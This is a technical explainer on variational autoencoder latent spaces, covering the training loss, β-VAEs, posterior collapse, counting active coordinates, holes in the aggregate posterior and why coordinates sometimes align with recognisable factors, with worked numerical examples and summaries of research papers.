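# Variational autoencoder latent spaces: how far they can be inspected and interpreted

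## What a variational autoencoder learns, and what it means to survey its latent space

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each item in a dataset into a small set of numbers and then rebuilds the item from them. These numbers are the item's latent coordinates, and the space of all their possible values is the latent space. For example, a VAE might compress an image of a handwritten digit from 784 pixel values to ten coordinates, or two. Anything the rebuilt image shows about that particular digit must have come through those coordinates, so people have hoped that inspecting them would show what the VAE has learned from its data.

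Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the model and its name. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, independently reached the same construction, with several layers of latent variables. Both papers address the statistical problem of fitting a probability model with unobserved variables to a large dataset. Inspecting the result was also an aim from the start. Rezende and colleagues list visualising high-dimensional data among the uses, and Kingma and Welling printed pictures of whole two-dimensional latent spaces.

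### From input to latent point and back

The encoder maps an input to two numbers for each latent coordinate, a mean and a standard deviation. These define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over latent points, called the posterior of that input. The model draws one point at random from the posterior, and the decoder turns it into an output. For black-and-white images, the output is the probability that each pixel is white.

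The random draw distinguishes a VAE from a plain autoencoder, whose encoder maps each input to a single fixed point. This matters for interpreting the latent space because the decoder receives many slightly different points for the same image during training, so it has to produce an acceptable copy from a small region. The implementation takes a noise value ε from a standard Gaussian and computes z = μ + σε, where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation. Because the randomness is in ε, outside both networks, ordinary gradient descent can train the encoder and decoder together.

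The remaining component is the prior, a fixed distribution over the latent space that does not depend on any input. Kingma and Welling chose a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and this is still the usual choice. To generate a new item, one draws a point from the prior and decodes it.

Strictly, "posterior", a term from Bayesian statistics, means the exact distribution over the latent points that could have produced a given input, according to the decoder. Computing that distribution requires an integral over the whole latent space, which is infeasible when the decoder is a neural network. The encoder approximates it, and this approximation is usually called the posterior too.

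### What the training loss rewards

Training minimises, on average over the data, a loss with two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoder's output is from the input, for instance by the squared differences between pixel values. It falls when the decoder can distinguish one input from another, so it favours narrow posteriors that are far apart. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The KL term favours broad posteriors that are all centred on the origin.

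When β = 1, the loss follows from probability theory, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows. The log-probability that the model assigns to an input equals the evidence lower bound (ELBO) plus the KL divergence between the encoder's posterior and the exact posterior. That divergence cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-probability. Raising the ELBO improves the generative model, brings the encoder closer to the exact posterior, or both. The loss above is the negative ELBO, and nothing in its derivation requires the latent coordinates to be interpretable to a person.

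Other values of β turn the model into a β-VAE. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes β as a control on how much information the latent space can carry. A higher β lets less information through, and reconstructions tend to get worse. When the decoder uses squared error, the balance between the two terms of the loss depends only on the product of β and the assumed noise variance of the pixels. This follows from the form of the loss used in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026). Models from two papers that both report β = 4 may therefore have been trained with quite different balances between the terms.

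For Gaussian distributions the KL term splits into one charge per coordinate. A coordinate with posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ costs

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

nats, by the formula that Kingma and Welling derived in 2013. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Take an input whose posterior has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 in some coordinate. The bracket comes to 4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61 = 7.62, and half of that is about 3.8 nats. Some 2 nats pay for the distance from the origin and 1.8 for the narrowness. To be worth using for this input, the coordinate has to lower the reconstruction error by at least 3.8 nats if β is 1, and by about 15 if β is 4.

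If a coordinate's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, its KL penalty is zero. The coordinate then carries no information about the input, because the decoder receives only noise from it. If this happens for every input, the coordinate has undergone posterior collapse.

Together, the two parts of the loss favor placing similar inputs near each other in the latent space. Burgess and colleagues explain that the KL term makes the posteriors spread into one another, and where they overlap, a point could have come from more than one input. Confusing similar images adds much less reconstruction error than confusing dissimilar ones, so the loss is lowest when similar inputs are neighbors. Kalinin derives the best possible decoder's output in an overlap, for squared error and a simplified dataset in which one prototype image stands for each class. The output is the average of the prototypes,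 weighted by the probability that the point belongs to each class. Midway between a 3 and an 8, such a decoder produces a blend of the two, even if no one has written a digit that looks like that.

### Where one input lies, and where the data lie

A posterior shows the place of a single input. To know where the data as a whole lie, one needs the aggregate posterior, which *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) writes as the plain average of the posteriors of all N training items:

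aggregate posterior(z) = (1/N) × [q(z|x₁) + … + q(z|x_N)]

Here q(z|x₁) is the posterior of the first item, and so on. The prior does not depend on the data, and it determines where the model samples when it generates.

Averaged over a dataset, the KL term is the sum of two quantities, a split Kalinin uses for the prototype model. The first is the mutual information between input and latent position, meaning how much a latent point reveals about the input it came from. The second is the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. In the extreme case where every input had the same posterior, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, the KL term would be 3.8 nats per input, but the latent points would reveal nothing about the inputs. This is why Burgess and colleagues treat the KL term as an upper limit on the information in a latent space rather than a measurement of it.

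The loss contains a term that pulls the aggregate posterior towards the prior, as *VAE with a VampPrior* (2017) points out, but training often does not make the two coincide. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes the resulting "holes", regions where the prior is high but training data almost never fall.

A hole may not show up in summary statistics. Suppose half the inputs have posterior mean −0.94 in some coordinate and the other half +0.94, all with standard deviation 0.35. The aggregate posterior then has mean 0 and variance of about 1, like the prior. But its density at the origin, where the prior peaks, is less than a tenth of the prior's. Kalinin shows that ideal training makes the aggregate posterior's mean and variance match the prior's, and stresses that this does not make the distribution Gaussian.

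The decoder still produces an output for a point in a hole, and that output may look good. In a two-dimensional VAE of handwritten digits, Kalinin compares the positions of the encoded data, the images that the decoder produces across the plane, an independent classifier's confidence in those images, and the ratio of the prior to the density of the encoded data. A point can be probable under the prior, have almost no encoded data near it, and still decode to an image that the classifier labels with confidence. A scatter plot of the encoded data usually shows only the posterior means, and adding the width of each posterior can substantially change how much the classes appear to overlap.

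### Why a VAE seemed easier to read than a plain autoencoder

A plain autoencoder minimises only reconstruction error, so its encoder may scatter the inputs in widely separated clumps, and the decoder is not trained on the gaps between them. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) gives the common account of how a VAE improves on this, in which the latent space is continuous, so that one can sample from it and interpolate between items, and the encodings keep similar items together while staying densely packed near the origin. Someone surveying the space therefore knows roughly where to look and can expect a small step to make a small change. Any point can also be decoded and inspected, which is an advantage over t-SNE, a method that projects high-dimensional data onto a flat scatter plot but provides no way to turn a blank spot on the plot into an image.

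In their first paper, Kingma and Welling laid an evenly spaced grid over a square, converted it into latent points spaced according to the Gaussian prior, and printed the decoded image at every point. The resulting sheet of small images shows nearly everything a model with two latent coordinates can produce. The method is practical only for a few dimensions, because a grid with 20 steps per coordinate has 400 points in two dimensions and about ten trillion in ten.

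Latent spaces are also only partly smooth. Burgess and colleagues trained a VAE with β = 1 on very simple images, each showing a single blurred blob at some position on a black canvas. Across much of the latent space, small steps moved the blob by small amounts. Elsewhere there were breaks where a small step made the blob jump, and near them the decoder sometimes drew two blobs. A model trained on the same data with β = 150 did not show this fragmentation.

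### The datasets behind much of the evidence

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is labelled with the digit it shows, but not with the digit's slant or stroke thickness.

dSprites is synthetic. Each image shows one white shape on a black background, and a program generated it from five factors: shape, scale, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Researchers therefore know exactly what there is to find, and can check a claim about a coordinate against the value that went into the image. Some experiments add colour.

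CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which have no complete list of factors. Burgess and colleagues gave their models 10 latent coordinates for dSprites and 32 for CelebA, with an information limit that rose to 25 nats for dSprites and 50 for CelebA. Success on dSprites is good evidence that a method can recover factors when they are few, independent and sharply defined, but weaker evidence that it can recover the factors behind faces.

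### Five questions for a survey

Surveyability is the degree to which a person with limited time can gain a correct overview of what a latent space encodes, where, and with what gaps. The word recalls Wittgenstein's "surveyable representation", as Peter Hacker translates it, which produces the understanding that consists in "seeing connections"; Savickey (2014), in *Wittgenstein and Hacker*, disputes Hacker's reading of it. *Inducing Interpretable Representations with Variational Autoencoders* (Siddharth, Paige and colleagues, 2016) uses a closely related notion, interpretability. It seeks a posterior "amenable to human inspection" and describes the coordinates of an ordinary VAE as entangled and not interpretable. But a latent space may be readable in some respects and not in others, so it helps to assess number, meaning, stability, position and coverage separately.

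Some of a model's latent coordinates may carry no information. Burgess and colleagues trained a model with ten coordinates on coloured dSprites. Two had a KL divergence of practically zero, and changing them had no effect on the output, which leaves eight to study. Kingma and Welling had already noticed in 2013 that superfluous latent variables did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the regularising effect of the loss.

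Eight coordinates may all be informative without any of them having a meaning we can name. A factor of variation is a nameable property that differs across the data, such as size or rotation, and a one-to-one match between coordinates and factors is called disentanglement. The blob images have two factors, horizontal and vertical position. The VAE with β = 1 spread them over four coordinates, so no one-to-one match was possible. With β = 150, the model used two coordinates.

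Stability concerns what happens to the latent coordinates when someone retrains the model. Suppose coordinate 3 rises with the slant of a digit. After a new random start, slant may appear in coordinate 7 with its sign reversed, which is only a nuisance. If the new coordinates are instead mixtures of the old ones, the old names no longer apply, although the reconstructed images can be just as good. Kalinin notes that a linear change of coordinates leaves reconstruction unchanged, because the encoder's output layer and the decoder's input layer can absorb it. Only the KL term can differ between the two versions, and for a rotation even that may stay the same, since a standard Gaussian prior is the same in every direction.

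Distance on a map of a latent space can be a poor measure of how different two images are. Kalinin's simplest case has two equally common classes and a single latent coordinate. Suppose the class centres sit at −0.94 and +0.94, as in the example of the hole, and the two prototype images then become ten times as different from each other. By Kalinin's formula, the centres move only to about ±0.97. In units of the posterior's standard deviation, each centre's distance from the origin grows from about 2.7 to a little over 4, but the square of that distance increases only with the logarithm of the dissimilarity.

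Coverage means whether an inspection finds rare cases. Suppose one in a thousand microscope images in a collection shows a defect. According to Kalinin, a rare state may form a small island of its own, collect in the boundary between two common states, develop a separate region there, or remain unresolved, depending on how frequent it is and how much it resembles the common ones. If the defect forms an island that takes up a thousandth of the prior's probability, a 400-point grid spaced according to the prior will place, on average, less than half a point on it. If the model has left the defect unresolved, a finer grid will not help, because the decoder's output at the defect's position is an average dominated by the common images.

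## How many coordinates carry information

The designer of a VAE chooses the number of latent coordinates before training, and training usually leaves many of them inactive. In *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a VAE with 50 coordinates on MNIST and found that 19 were active. The same architecture had 28 active coordinates on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Adding more coordinates did not raise the count. Someone inspecting the MNIST model therefore has only 19 coordinates to examine, but must first identify them.

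### Counting active coordinates

The test that Burda and colleagues introduced needs only the encoder. One encodes every item in the dataset, notes the coordinate's posterior mean μ(x) each time, and computes

A = variance of μ(x) over the data

A coordinate counts as active if A is above 0.01. This threshold is arbitrary, but in every model tested the values of A fell into two widely separated groups, so a somewhat different threshold would have given nearly the same count. Deleting the inactive coordinates changed the log-probability of the test images by less than 0.06 nats, out of a total of around 87 nats per MNIST image.

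The alternative is to use the KL divergence of each coordinate. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) write that nobody had measured collapse consistently. They define a coordinate as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior is below ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. Their main results use ε = 0.01 nats and δ = 0.01.

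The two tests give different results for a coordinate whose posterior is the same for every input but differs from the prior. Its KL divergence is positive, so it has not collapsed by the KL definition, but its A is zero.

Both tests can also miss a coordinate that matters for only a few inputs. Suppose one microscope image in 2,000 shows a defect, and one coordinate's posterior has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.1 for those images but equals the prior for all the others. Then A is about 0.0005 × 16 = 0.008, just under the threshold, and the KL divergence is zero for 99.95% of the images. Either test would discard the only coordinate in which the defect appears. The coordinate's KL divergence is 9.8 nats for an image with the defect, so ranking coordinates by their largest KL divergence over the dataset, as well as by the average, would reveal it.

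*Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (2026) calls a coordinate like this a mixed variable, meaning that it has characteristics of both active and passive variables. Passive variables carry little or no information.

### The cut-off in a linear VAE

In a linear VAE, a simple model, one can calculate which coordinates will carry information. The posterior mean is a linear function of the input, and the decoder's output is a linear function of the latent point. One can therefore analyze each principal direction of the data (those that principal component analysis finds) separately.

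Let λ be the variance of the data along one such direction, and let v be the decoder's noise variance, which is the variance it assumes for the data around its output. The posterior mean of the corresponding coordinate has variance m² across the data, and its posterior variance is σ² for every data point.

1. The best linear decoder leaves an average squared error of λσ²/(m² + σ²). This depends only on the ratio of m² to σ², so multiplying both by the same number does not affect reconstruction.
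2. The average KL divergence is ½(m² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). For a given ratio of m² to σ², it is lowest when m² + σ² = 1. The squared error is then λσ² and the KL divergence is −½ ln σ².
3. What remains is a loss in one unknown, λσ²/(2v) − (β/2) ln σ², where σ² lies between 0 and 1. Its slope is zero at σ² = βv/λ.
4. If λ is greater than βv, that point lies below 1 and the coordinate is active, with a KL divergence of ½ ln(λ/βv). If λ is βv or less, the loss keeps falling all the way to σ² = 1. There m² is zero and the coordinate has collapsed.

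A direction of the data stays active only if its variance exceeds β times the noise variance. Lucas and colleagues derived this condition for β = 1, and *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) proved it with β included.

In a simple example, the data have variances of 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 along four directions, the model has four coordinates, and the noise variance is 1. The data's total variance is 8.1.

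| β | Active coordinates | KL divergence of each (nats) | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.15, 0.69, 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.80, 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 7.1 |

In this model, A equals m², or 1 − βv/λ. At β = 1, the two active coordinates have A = 0.8 and A = 0.5, far above the threshold of Burda and colleagues. An active direction could fall below that threshold only if its variance exceeded the cut-off by 1% or less.

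1 − βv/λ is also the share of a deviation that remains when one encodes an input and decodes its posterior mean. For the strongest direction, this is 80% at β = 1 but only 20% at β = 4. Besides removing the weaker directions, a high β therefore makes the remaining variation look smaller than it is. Wang and Ziyin contrast this with building a model with fewer coordinates, which drops the weaker directions without shrinking the rest. In the example, a model with a single coordinate and β = 1 would leave a squared error of 4.1, compared with 7.1 when only one coordinate remains at β = 4.

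### Deep networks

Real VAEs are not linear, but the linear cut-off carries over well in some settings. Kalinin considers a curved decoder and two equally common classes, with prototype images at +a and −a. The classes separate in the latent space once a² exceeds β times the noise variance. This matches the linear condition, because a² is the variance of such data.

Wang and Ziyin tested their formula on VAEs with nonlinear encoders and decoders. On synthetic data, it correctly predicted the value of β at which every coordinate collapses. On MNIST, they gave a model five coordinates and raised β past successive predicted cut-offs. The generated images grew blurrier and more alike until, at complete collapse around β = 5, the model produced the same image every time. *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders* (2020) calculates the activity of each coordinate from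 the data before training. In its tests on MNIST at six values of β between 1 and 20, the calculated activities were a good indicator of how many coordinates would be active, including with a nonlinear decoder.

Lucas and colleagues varied the noise variance instead, in deep VAEs with 200 coordinates for MNIST and 500 for CelebA. On MNIST the share of collapsed coordinates fell steadily, as the linear theory predicts, from 90% at a noise variance of 10 to 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and zero at 0.01. On CelebA it fell from 81% at 10 to 3% at 1, rose to 75% at 0.3, then fell to 33% at 0.1 and zero at 0.03. A lower cut-off should never reduce the number of active coordinates, so something other than the cut-off affected the CelebA results in the middle of that range.

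These experiments also show how much the count depends on the noise variance, a setting that may have received little thought. Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations fix it at 1. A count such as 19 active coordinates is therefore a property of the dataset, architecture, β and noise variance together.

### What a short list leaves out

A latent space with fewer active coordinates is quicker to inspect. In the worked example, there are two coordinates to inspect at β = 1 rather than four. Wang and Ziyin also argue that partial collapse can be desirable, because dropping weak directions helps remove noise from the data.

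Someone inspecting the latent space cannot see the dropped factors, or tell that any are missing. Suppose the third direction in the example had a variance of zero instead of 0.8. At β = 1 the optimal model would have the same two active coordinates, with the same posterior means, widths and distribution over the latent space, so nobody could tell the two datasets apart by studying the latent space alone. To notice the difference, one has to compare inputs with their reconstructions and check whether the errors share a pattern, which would mean the model has left something out.

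The cut-off also does not depend on whether a factor matters to anyone. The variance a factor contributes to an image dataset depends on how many pixels it changes, by how much and how often. If the defect that appears in one image in 2,000 changes an image by a squared distance of 100, it contributes a variance of only about 0.05, well below a cut-off of 1. The same defect would contribute 25 if it appeared in half of the images.

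For rare cases, however, the linear rule underestimates what the best model would contain. A nonlinear VAE could place the defective images far from the rest, as in the earlier example. This would add 9.8 nats of KL divergence per defective image but reduce its reconstruction error by close to 50 nats when β and the noise variance are both 1. Training may never reach this solution, because the first small steps away from the collapsed state raise the loss. Kalinin finds the same situation in the prototype model, where separating classes of unequal frequency can be the better solution while the merged state is still stable.

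Choosing a small number of coordinates in advance is also risky, because the linear model then loses its weakest directions. According to Kalinin's analysis of nonlinear models, when there are too few dimensions, the surplus factors may also mix with others or fold into the same coordinate, which makes the remaining coordinates harder to name.

### Posterior means and posterior samples

The decoder trains on random samples from each posterior, but people mostly work with the posterior means afterwards. A coordinate can look informative in the means even when it is useless in the samples.

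Suppose an idle coordinate has a posterior standard deviation of almost exactly 1, and its mean is a scaled-down copy of an active coordinate's mean, with a standard deviation over the data of 0.03. Its A is then 0.0009. The two coordinates' means correlate perfectly, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Their samples have a correlation of at most 0.03, because the noise in the idle coordinate is more than thirty times larger than the copied signal. A correlation table computed from means would therefore suggest that the two coordinates encode the same thing, even though the decoder receives almost nothing but noise from the idle one.

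*Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* cites Locatello and colleagues (2019) and Bonheme and Grzes (2023) for the finding that passive variables correlate with other variables. It infers that passive variables may carry some information and that discarding them is therefore problematic, and it proposes a definition of active and passive that does not depend on the choice of prior. Burda and colleagues measured only a tiny loss when they deleted inactive coordinates, but this is compatible with those coordinates carrying some information. They measured the decoder's loss, and a classifier that uses the means as input could magnify the faint variation in these coordinates and use it. Correlation alone does not show whether the classifier would gain anything, because a coordinate that only copies an active one adds no information.

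The reverse also happens, where the encoder varies a coordinate noticeably but the output hardly responds. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025), which concerns compact approximations to physical simulations, ranks the ten coordinates of a β-VAE by standard deviation. Changing the third most active coordinate made no significant difference to the decoded result. A count of informative coordinates based on the encoder therefore needs to be checked against the decoder's output.

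Doing that check by hand is slow. Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024) use a VAE in a system that steers a car. In *Exploring Latent Pathways*, they point out that changing coordinates one at a time does not scale to large latent spaces and does not readily expose the uninformative ones. Their automated version moves each coordinate up and down, keeps the 10% of pixels that change most, and names the kind of object those pixels belong to. Because it always keeps 10% of the pixels, however little they change, it can also name a coordinate that has no visible effect. It is safer to discard such coordinates before naming the rest.

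### Why coordinates collapse

Lucas and colleagues showed that coordinates can collapse without either of the causes researchers first blamed, the KL term and decoders powerful enough to model the data without any latent information. Coordinates collapse even with a linear decoder, which is about as weak as a decoder can be. They also proved that, for a linear VAE, training on the ELBO creates no local optima that are absent from the exact log-probability of the data. In a test on 1,000 MNIST images, they set the noise variance to the best value for a model with 50 components and then added more components. Beyond about 200, each addition lowered the exact log-probability. When the noise variance is too large, leaving some coordinates empty therefore gives a higher exact log-probability.

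Burda and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the objective from that of the optimisation by switching objectives during training. They compared a VAE with an importance-weighted autoencoder, which has the same architecture but trains on a tighter bound, computed from several posterior samples at once. On MNIST, the VAE ended with 19 active coordinates and the importance-weighted autoencoder with 25. Further training on the tighter bound raised the VAE's count to 22, while further training on the VAE objective lowered the importance-weighted autoencoder's count to 23. The objective therefore affects how many coordinates are active. But neither model reached the count of one trained on the new objective from the start, so the count also depends on the course of training.

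Stronger evidence for the role of optimisation comes from models that learn the noise variance along with their other parameters. Lucas and colleagues trained CelebA models from different initial noise variances. One started at 10 and ended at 0.096, with 53% of its coordinates collapsed. Another started at 0.001 and ended at a similar value, 0.104, with none collapsed. The model without collapse had the worse ELBO, so having many active coordinates is not a sign of a better fit.

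A popular remedy is to begin training with β = 0 and raise it gradually to 1. Lucas and colleagues found that this kept more coordinates active at first, but with a fixed noise variance the collapse returned once β reached 1. The remedy worked better when the model could also learn a smaller noise variance while β was rising, as one would expect from the cut-off.

A narrower dispute concerns whether learning the encoder's variance contributes to collapse. Wang and Ziyin obtain the same cut-off whether the encoder learns the variance of its posteriors or keeps it equal to the prior's, and conclude that collapse comes from the part of the KL term that pulls posterior means towards the origin. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, argue that learnable variances are also a cause. If all variances are fixed and equal, rotating the latent space does not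 change the loss. For example, a model with four coordinates that has learned two directions of the data may spread them over all four, leaving none empty. With learnable variances, the optimum gives each direction its own coordinate and leaves the other two at the prior.

Both results are correct because Wang and Ziyin count the directions a model has learned, while Dang and colleagues count empty coordinates. Counting the non-empty coordinates gives the number of learned directions only if the model encodes each direction in its own coordinate. A principal component analysis of the posterior means would find two directions whether or not the model does this.

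Dang and colleagues also study conditional VAEs, whose decoder receives a second input, such as a digit's label. They prove that the correlation between this input and the output affects how many coordinates collapse. A factor that the decoder can get from the label need not be encoded in the latent space, so its absence there does not mean that the model failed to learn it.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, look for the cause of posterior collapse in the model and the data rather than in training. They call a latent variable non-identifiable if the data are equally probable whatever value it takes, and prove that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the variable is non-identifiable. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data given the latent value, so it equals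 the prior exactly when that probability is the same for every latent value.

Their main example is a VAE with an extra latent variable that assigns each item to one of two clusters. The dataset has 5,000 items from two well-separated clusters, and the decoder is fully flexible. In one solution, the model's clusters match the real ones. In another, each of the model's clusters covers the entire dataset, so cluster membership carries no information and its posterior collapses. Both solutions give the data exactly the same probability, so maximising that probability does not favour the informative one.

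The theorem describes the collapsed state precisely but does not explain why training leads to it. In the linear example at β = 1, the third and fourth coordinates are non-identifiable in this sense because the decoder gives them zero weight. The weights are zero because encoding directions with variances of 0.8 and 0.3 would raise the KL term by more than it would lower the reconstruction loss. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an overly restrictive encoder can make the approximate posterior collapse when the exact posterior has not.

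They propose a decoder that must give a different output distribution for every latent point, and they report less collapse with it on synthetic and real data. This requirement rules out exact collapse but doesn't guarantee a useful amount of information, since a decoder could multiply a coordinate by one millionth and still satisfy it.

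## Why coordinates sometimes line up with recognisable factors

Neither reconstruction nor a standard Gaussian prior favours one rotation of the latent space over another, so it is surprising that VAEs ever learn coordinates that match recognisable factors. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) illustrates this with a model that has separate coordinates for face angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, each coordinate is a mixture of all three.

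They prove that rotation also leaves the ELBO unchanged, as long as the encoder can rotate its posteriors too. An ordinary encoder cannot, because its posteriors have diagonal covariance matrices, which leave out any correlation between the noise in different coordinates. With two coordinates, its posteriors are ellipses with axes parallel to the latent axes, and it cannot represent a tilted ellipse. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers adopted this restriction mainly to make computation easier, hence the "accident" in their title.

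### What a tilted decoder costs

A smooth decoder is nearly linear over short distances, where a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each column of the Jacobian corresponds to one latent coordinate and lists how fast each output value changes as that coordinate increases. Noise in a coordinate adds a squared error equal to the variance of the noise times the squared length of that coordinate's column.

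Rolínek and colleagues give an example of a decoder with two coordinates and three output values. Its columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths of 50 and 3. When both coordinates are encoded precisely, the KL term depends on the posterior standard deviations almost entirely through their logarithms, so it stays nearly constant if their product is fixed. For a given product, the error is smallest when the first coordinate, which affects the output more, is encoded precisely and the second loosely. This minimum error is 24.5 times the product. Rotating the coordinates by 45° changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5. Both coordinates are then best encoded with similar precision, and the minimum error rises to 52.4 times the product.

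In general, the smallest error depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latent space does not change the area of the parallelogram that two columns span, so the product is lowest when the columns are perpendicular. The original columns above are slightly off a right angle, and correcting that would bring 24.5 down to 23.2. Rolínek and colleagues prove the corresponding result for curved decoders with any number of coordinates, assuming that each coordinate is either precise or idle and that the posterior means may only rotate. They show that in every optimal solution, the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular at every data point. The latent axes then follow the decoder's local principal directions, which are the step that changes the output most and the steps at right angles to it.

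Kalinin gives the cost of misalignment as a formula:

alignment cost = ½ × (sum of ln Pₐₐ − ln det P), where P = I + G/τ²

G is the decoder metric, a square matrix with the squared lengths of the Jacobian's columns on its diagonal and the columns' inner products elsewhere. τ² is the effective noise variance, β times the decoder's noise variance. P is the precision (inverse covariance) that the best posterior would have if its coordinates could be correlated, and Pₐₐ are its diagonal entries. The penalty is zero when P is diagonal and positive otherwise.

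If a decoder metric has entries 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and τ² = 1, then P has diagonal entries 10 and 2 and determinant 20. The penalty is zero because ln 10 + ln 2 = ln 20. Rotating by 45° makes both diagonal entries 6 but leaves the determinant at 20, so the penalty rises to ½ ln(36/20), or about 0.29 nats.

| Entries of the metric | Cost when aligned | Cost at 10° | Cost at 45° |
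|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.29 |
| 5 and 4 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With entries 4 and 4, the best posterior is a circle, so any pair of perpendicular axes does equally well. With 5 and 4 there is a best pair, but its loss is only slightly lower than that of the others, and training could easily stop elsewhere. Even with 9 and 1, turning the axes 10° away from the best pair raises the loss by less than a twentieth of a nat. We should therefore expect clean alignment only where factors differ clearly in how much they change the output.

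The formula also suggests why a higher β helps. In a linear VAE, metric entries of 9 and 1 correspond to data variances of 10 and 2 with a noise variance of 1. Raising β divides both precisions by the same number, so the penalty for a 45° tilt stays at 0.29 nats until the weaker coordinate collapses at β = 2. But the loss multiplies this penalty by β, so the pressure towards aligned axes grows with β.

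The same pressure applies to boundaries between classes. Kalinin calculates that a boundary at 45° to the axes of a two-dimensional latent space incurs a penalty up to 0.35 nats higher than one parallel to an axis, even after the model has readjusted to it.

### Experiments with other posteriors

If this explanation is right, an encoder that can describe tilted ellipses should lose the alignment. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by training a β-VAE with a full covariance matrix. They measured how far the decoder's principal directions were from the latent axes, and scored disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards a coordinate for carrying much more information about a factor than any other coordinate does. The results on dSprites were:

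| Model | Distance from aligned axes | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, ordinary posterior | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| VAE, ordinary posterior | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 1.73 | 0.12 |

Random decoders had a distance of 1.86, so the full-covariance model was hardly better aligned than chance. Among repeated runs of the same ordinary β-VAE, better-aligned runs also tended to score higher.

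The effect was much weaker on MNIST, where an ordinary VAE had a distance of 1.59, compared with 1.93 for one with a full covariance and 2.11 for random decoders. Even on dSprites, a score of 0.33 is far from one factor per coordinate. The restriction on the posterior pushes the axes towards a particular orientation, but they are often still far from it after training.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the β-VAE's posterior with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can bend a Gaussian into many other shapes. They kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. Averaged over ten random starts, the mutual information gap, a score similar to the one above, fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes, another synthetic image dataset. Four other scores also fell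 on both datasets. The full-covariance comparison isolates the cause better, because a flow changes the shape of the posterior in more ways than tilting it. But a flexible posterior can also match the prior more closely, and if a good match produced disentanglement, the scores should have risen.

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, varied both β and the form of the posterior in VAEs with ten coordinates on dSprites. Alignment and disentanglement both broadly increased with β under the usual diagonal posteriors, but showed no clear trend under posteriors with full covariances. This is the expected result if β strengthens a preference that only the diagonal posterior creates.

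### Perpendicular effects are not sufficient

Rolínek and colleagues relied on approximations to connect the posterior to the decoder. Allen uses an exact relation instead. For a Gaussian decoder with noise variance v, the best posterior for an input x has precision

I + (1/βv) × average of (G − C)

where the average runs over the posterior. G is again the decoder metric. C combines the curvature of the decoder with the error it makes in reconstructing x, and vanishes if the decoder is linear.

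A diagonal posterior therefore encourages the average of G − C to be diagonal, which is weaker than requiring G to be diagonal at every point. Off-diagonal parts of G may cancel against C, or against opposite values elsewhere in the same posterior. The constraint also doesn't apply in regions that no posterior covers. Allen suggests that these gaps may be why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently. They also offer another reason for the effect of β, since a higher β widens the posteriors, which then cover more of the space and overlap more.

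Allen defines disentanglement as a split of the distribution of the decoder's noise-free outputs into independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by one coordinate. He proves that this split occurs exactly when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are perpendicular and the rate at which each coordinate changes the output depends on that coordinate alone.

The position of a ball on a field, an example Simon and colleagues use for a different purpose, shows why the condition on rates is needed. We can describe the position by a distance along each side of the field, or by a distance from the centre and an angle. Moving outwards and moving around the centre are at right angles everywhere, so distance and angle meet the perpendicularity condition. But a turn of one degree moves the ball ten times as far at 50 metres from the centre as at 5 metres. The rate for the angle depends on the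 distance, so this second description fails Allen's definition. Ordinary posteriors encourage constant rates less directly than they encourage perpendicular columns. In Allen's measurements on dSprites, the metric was visibly closer to diagonal than the curvature term was.

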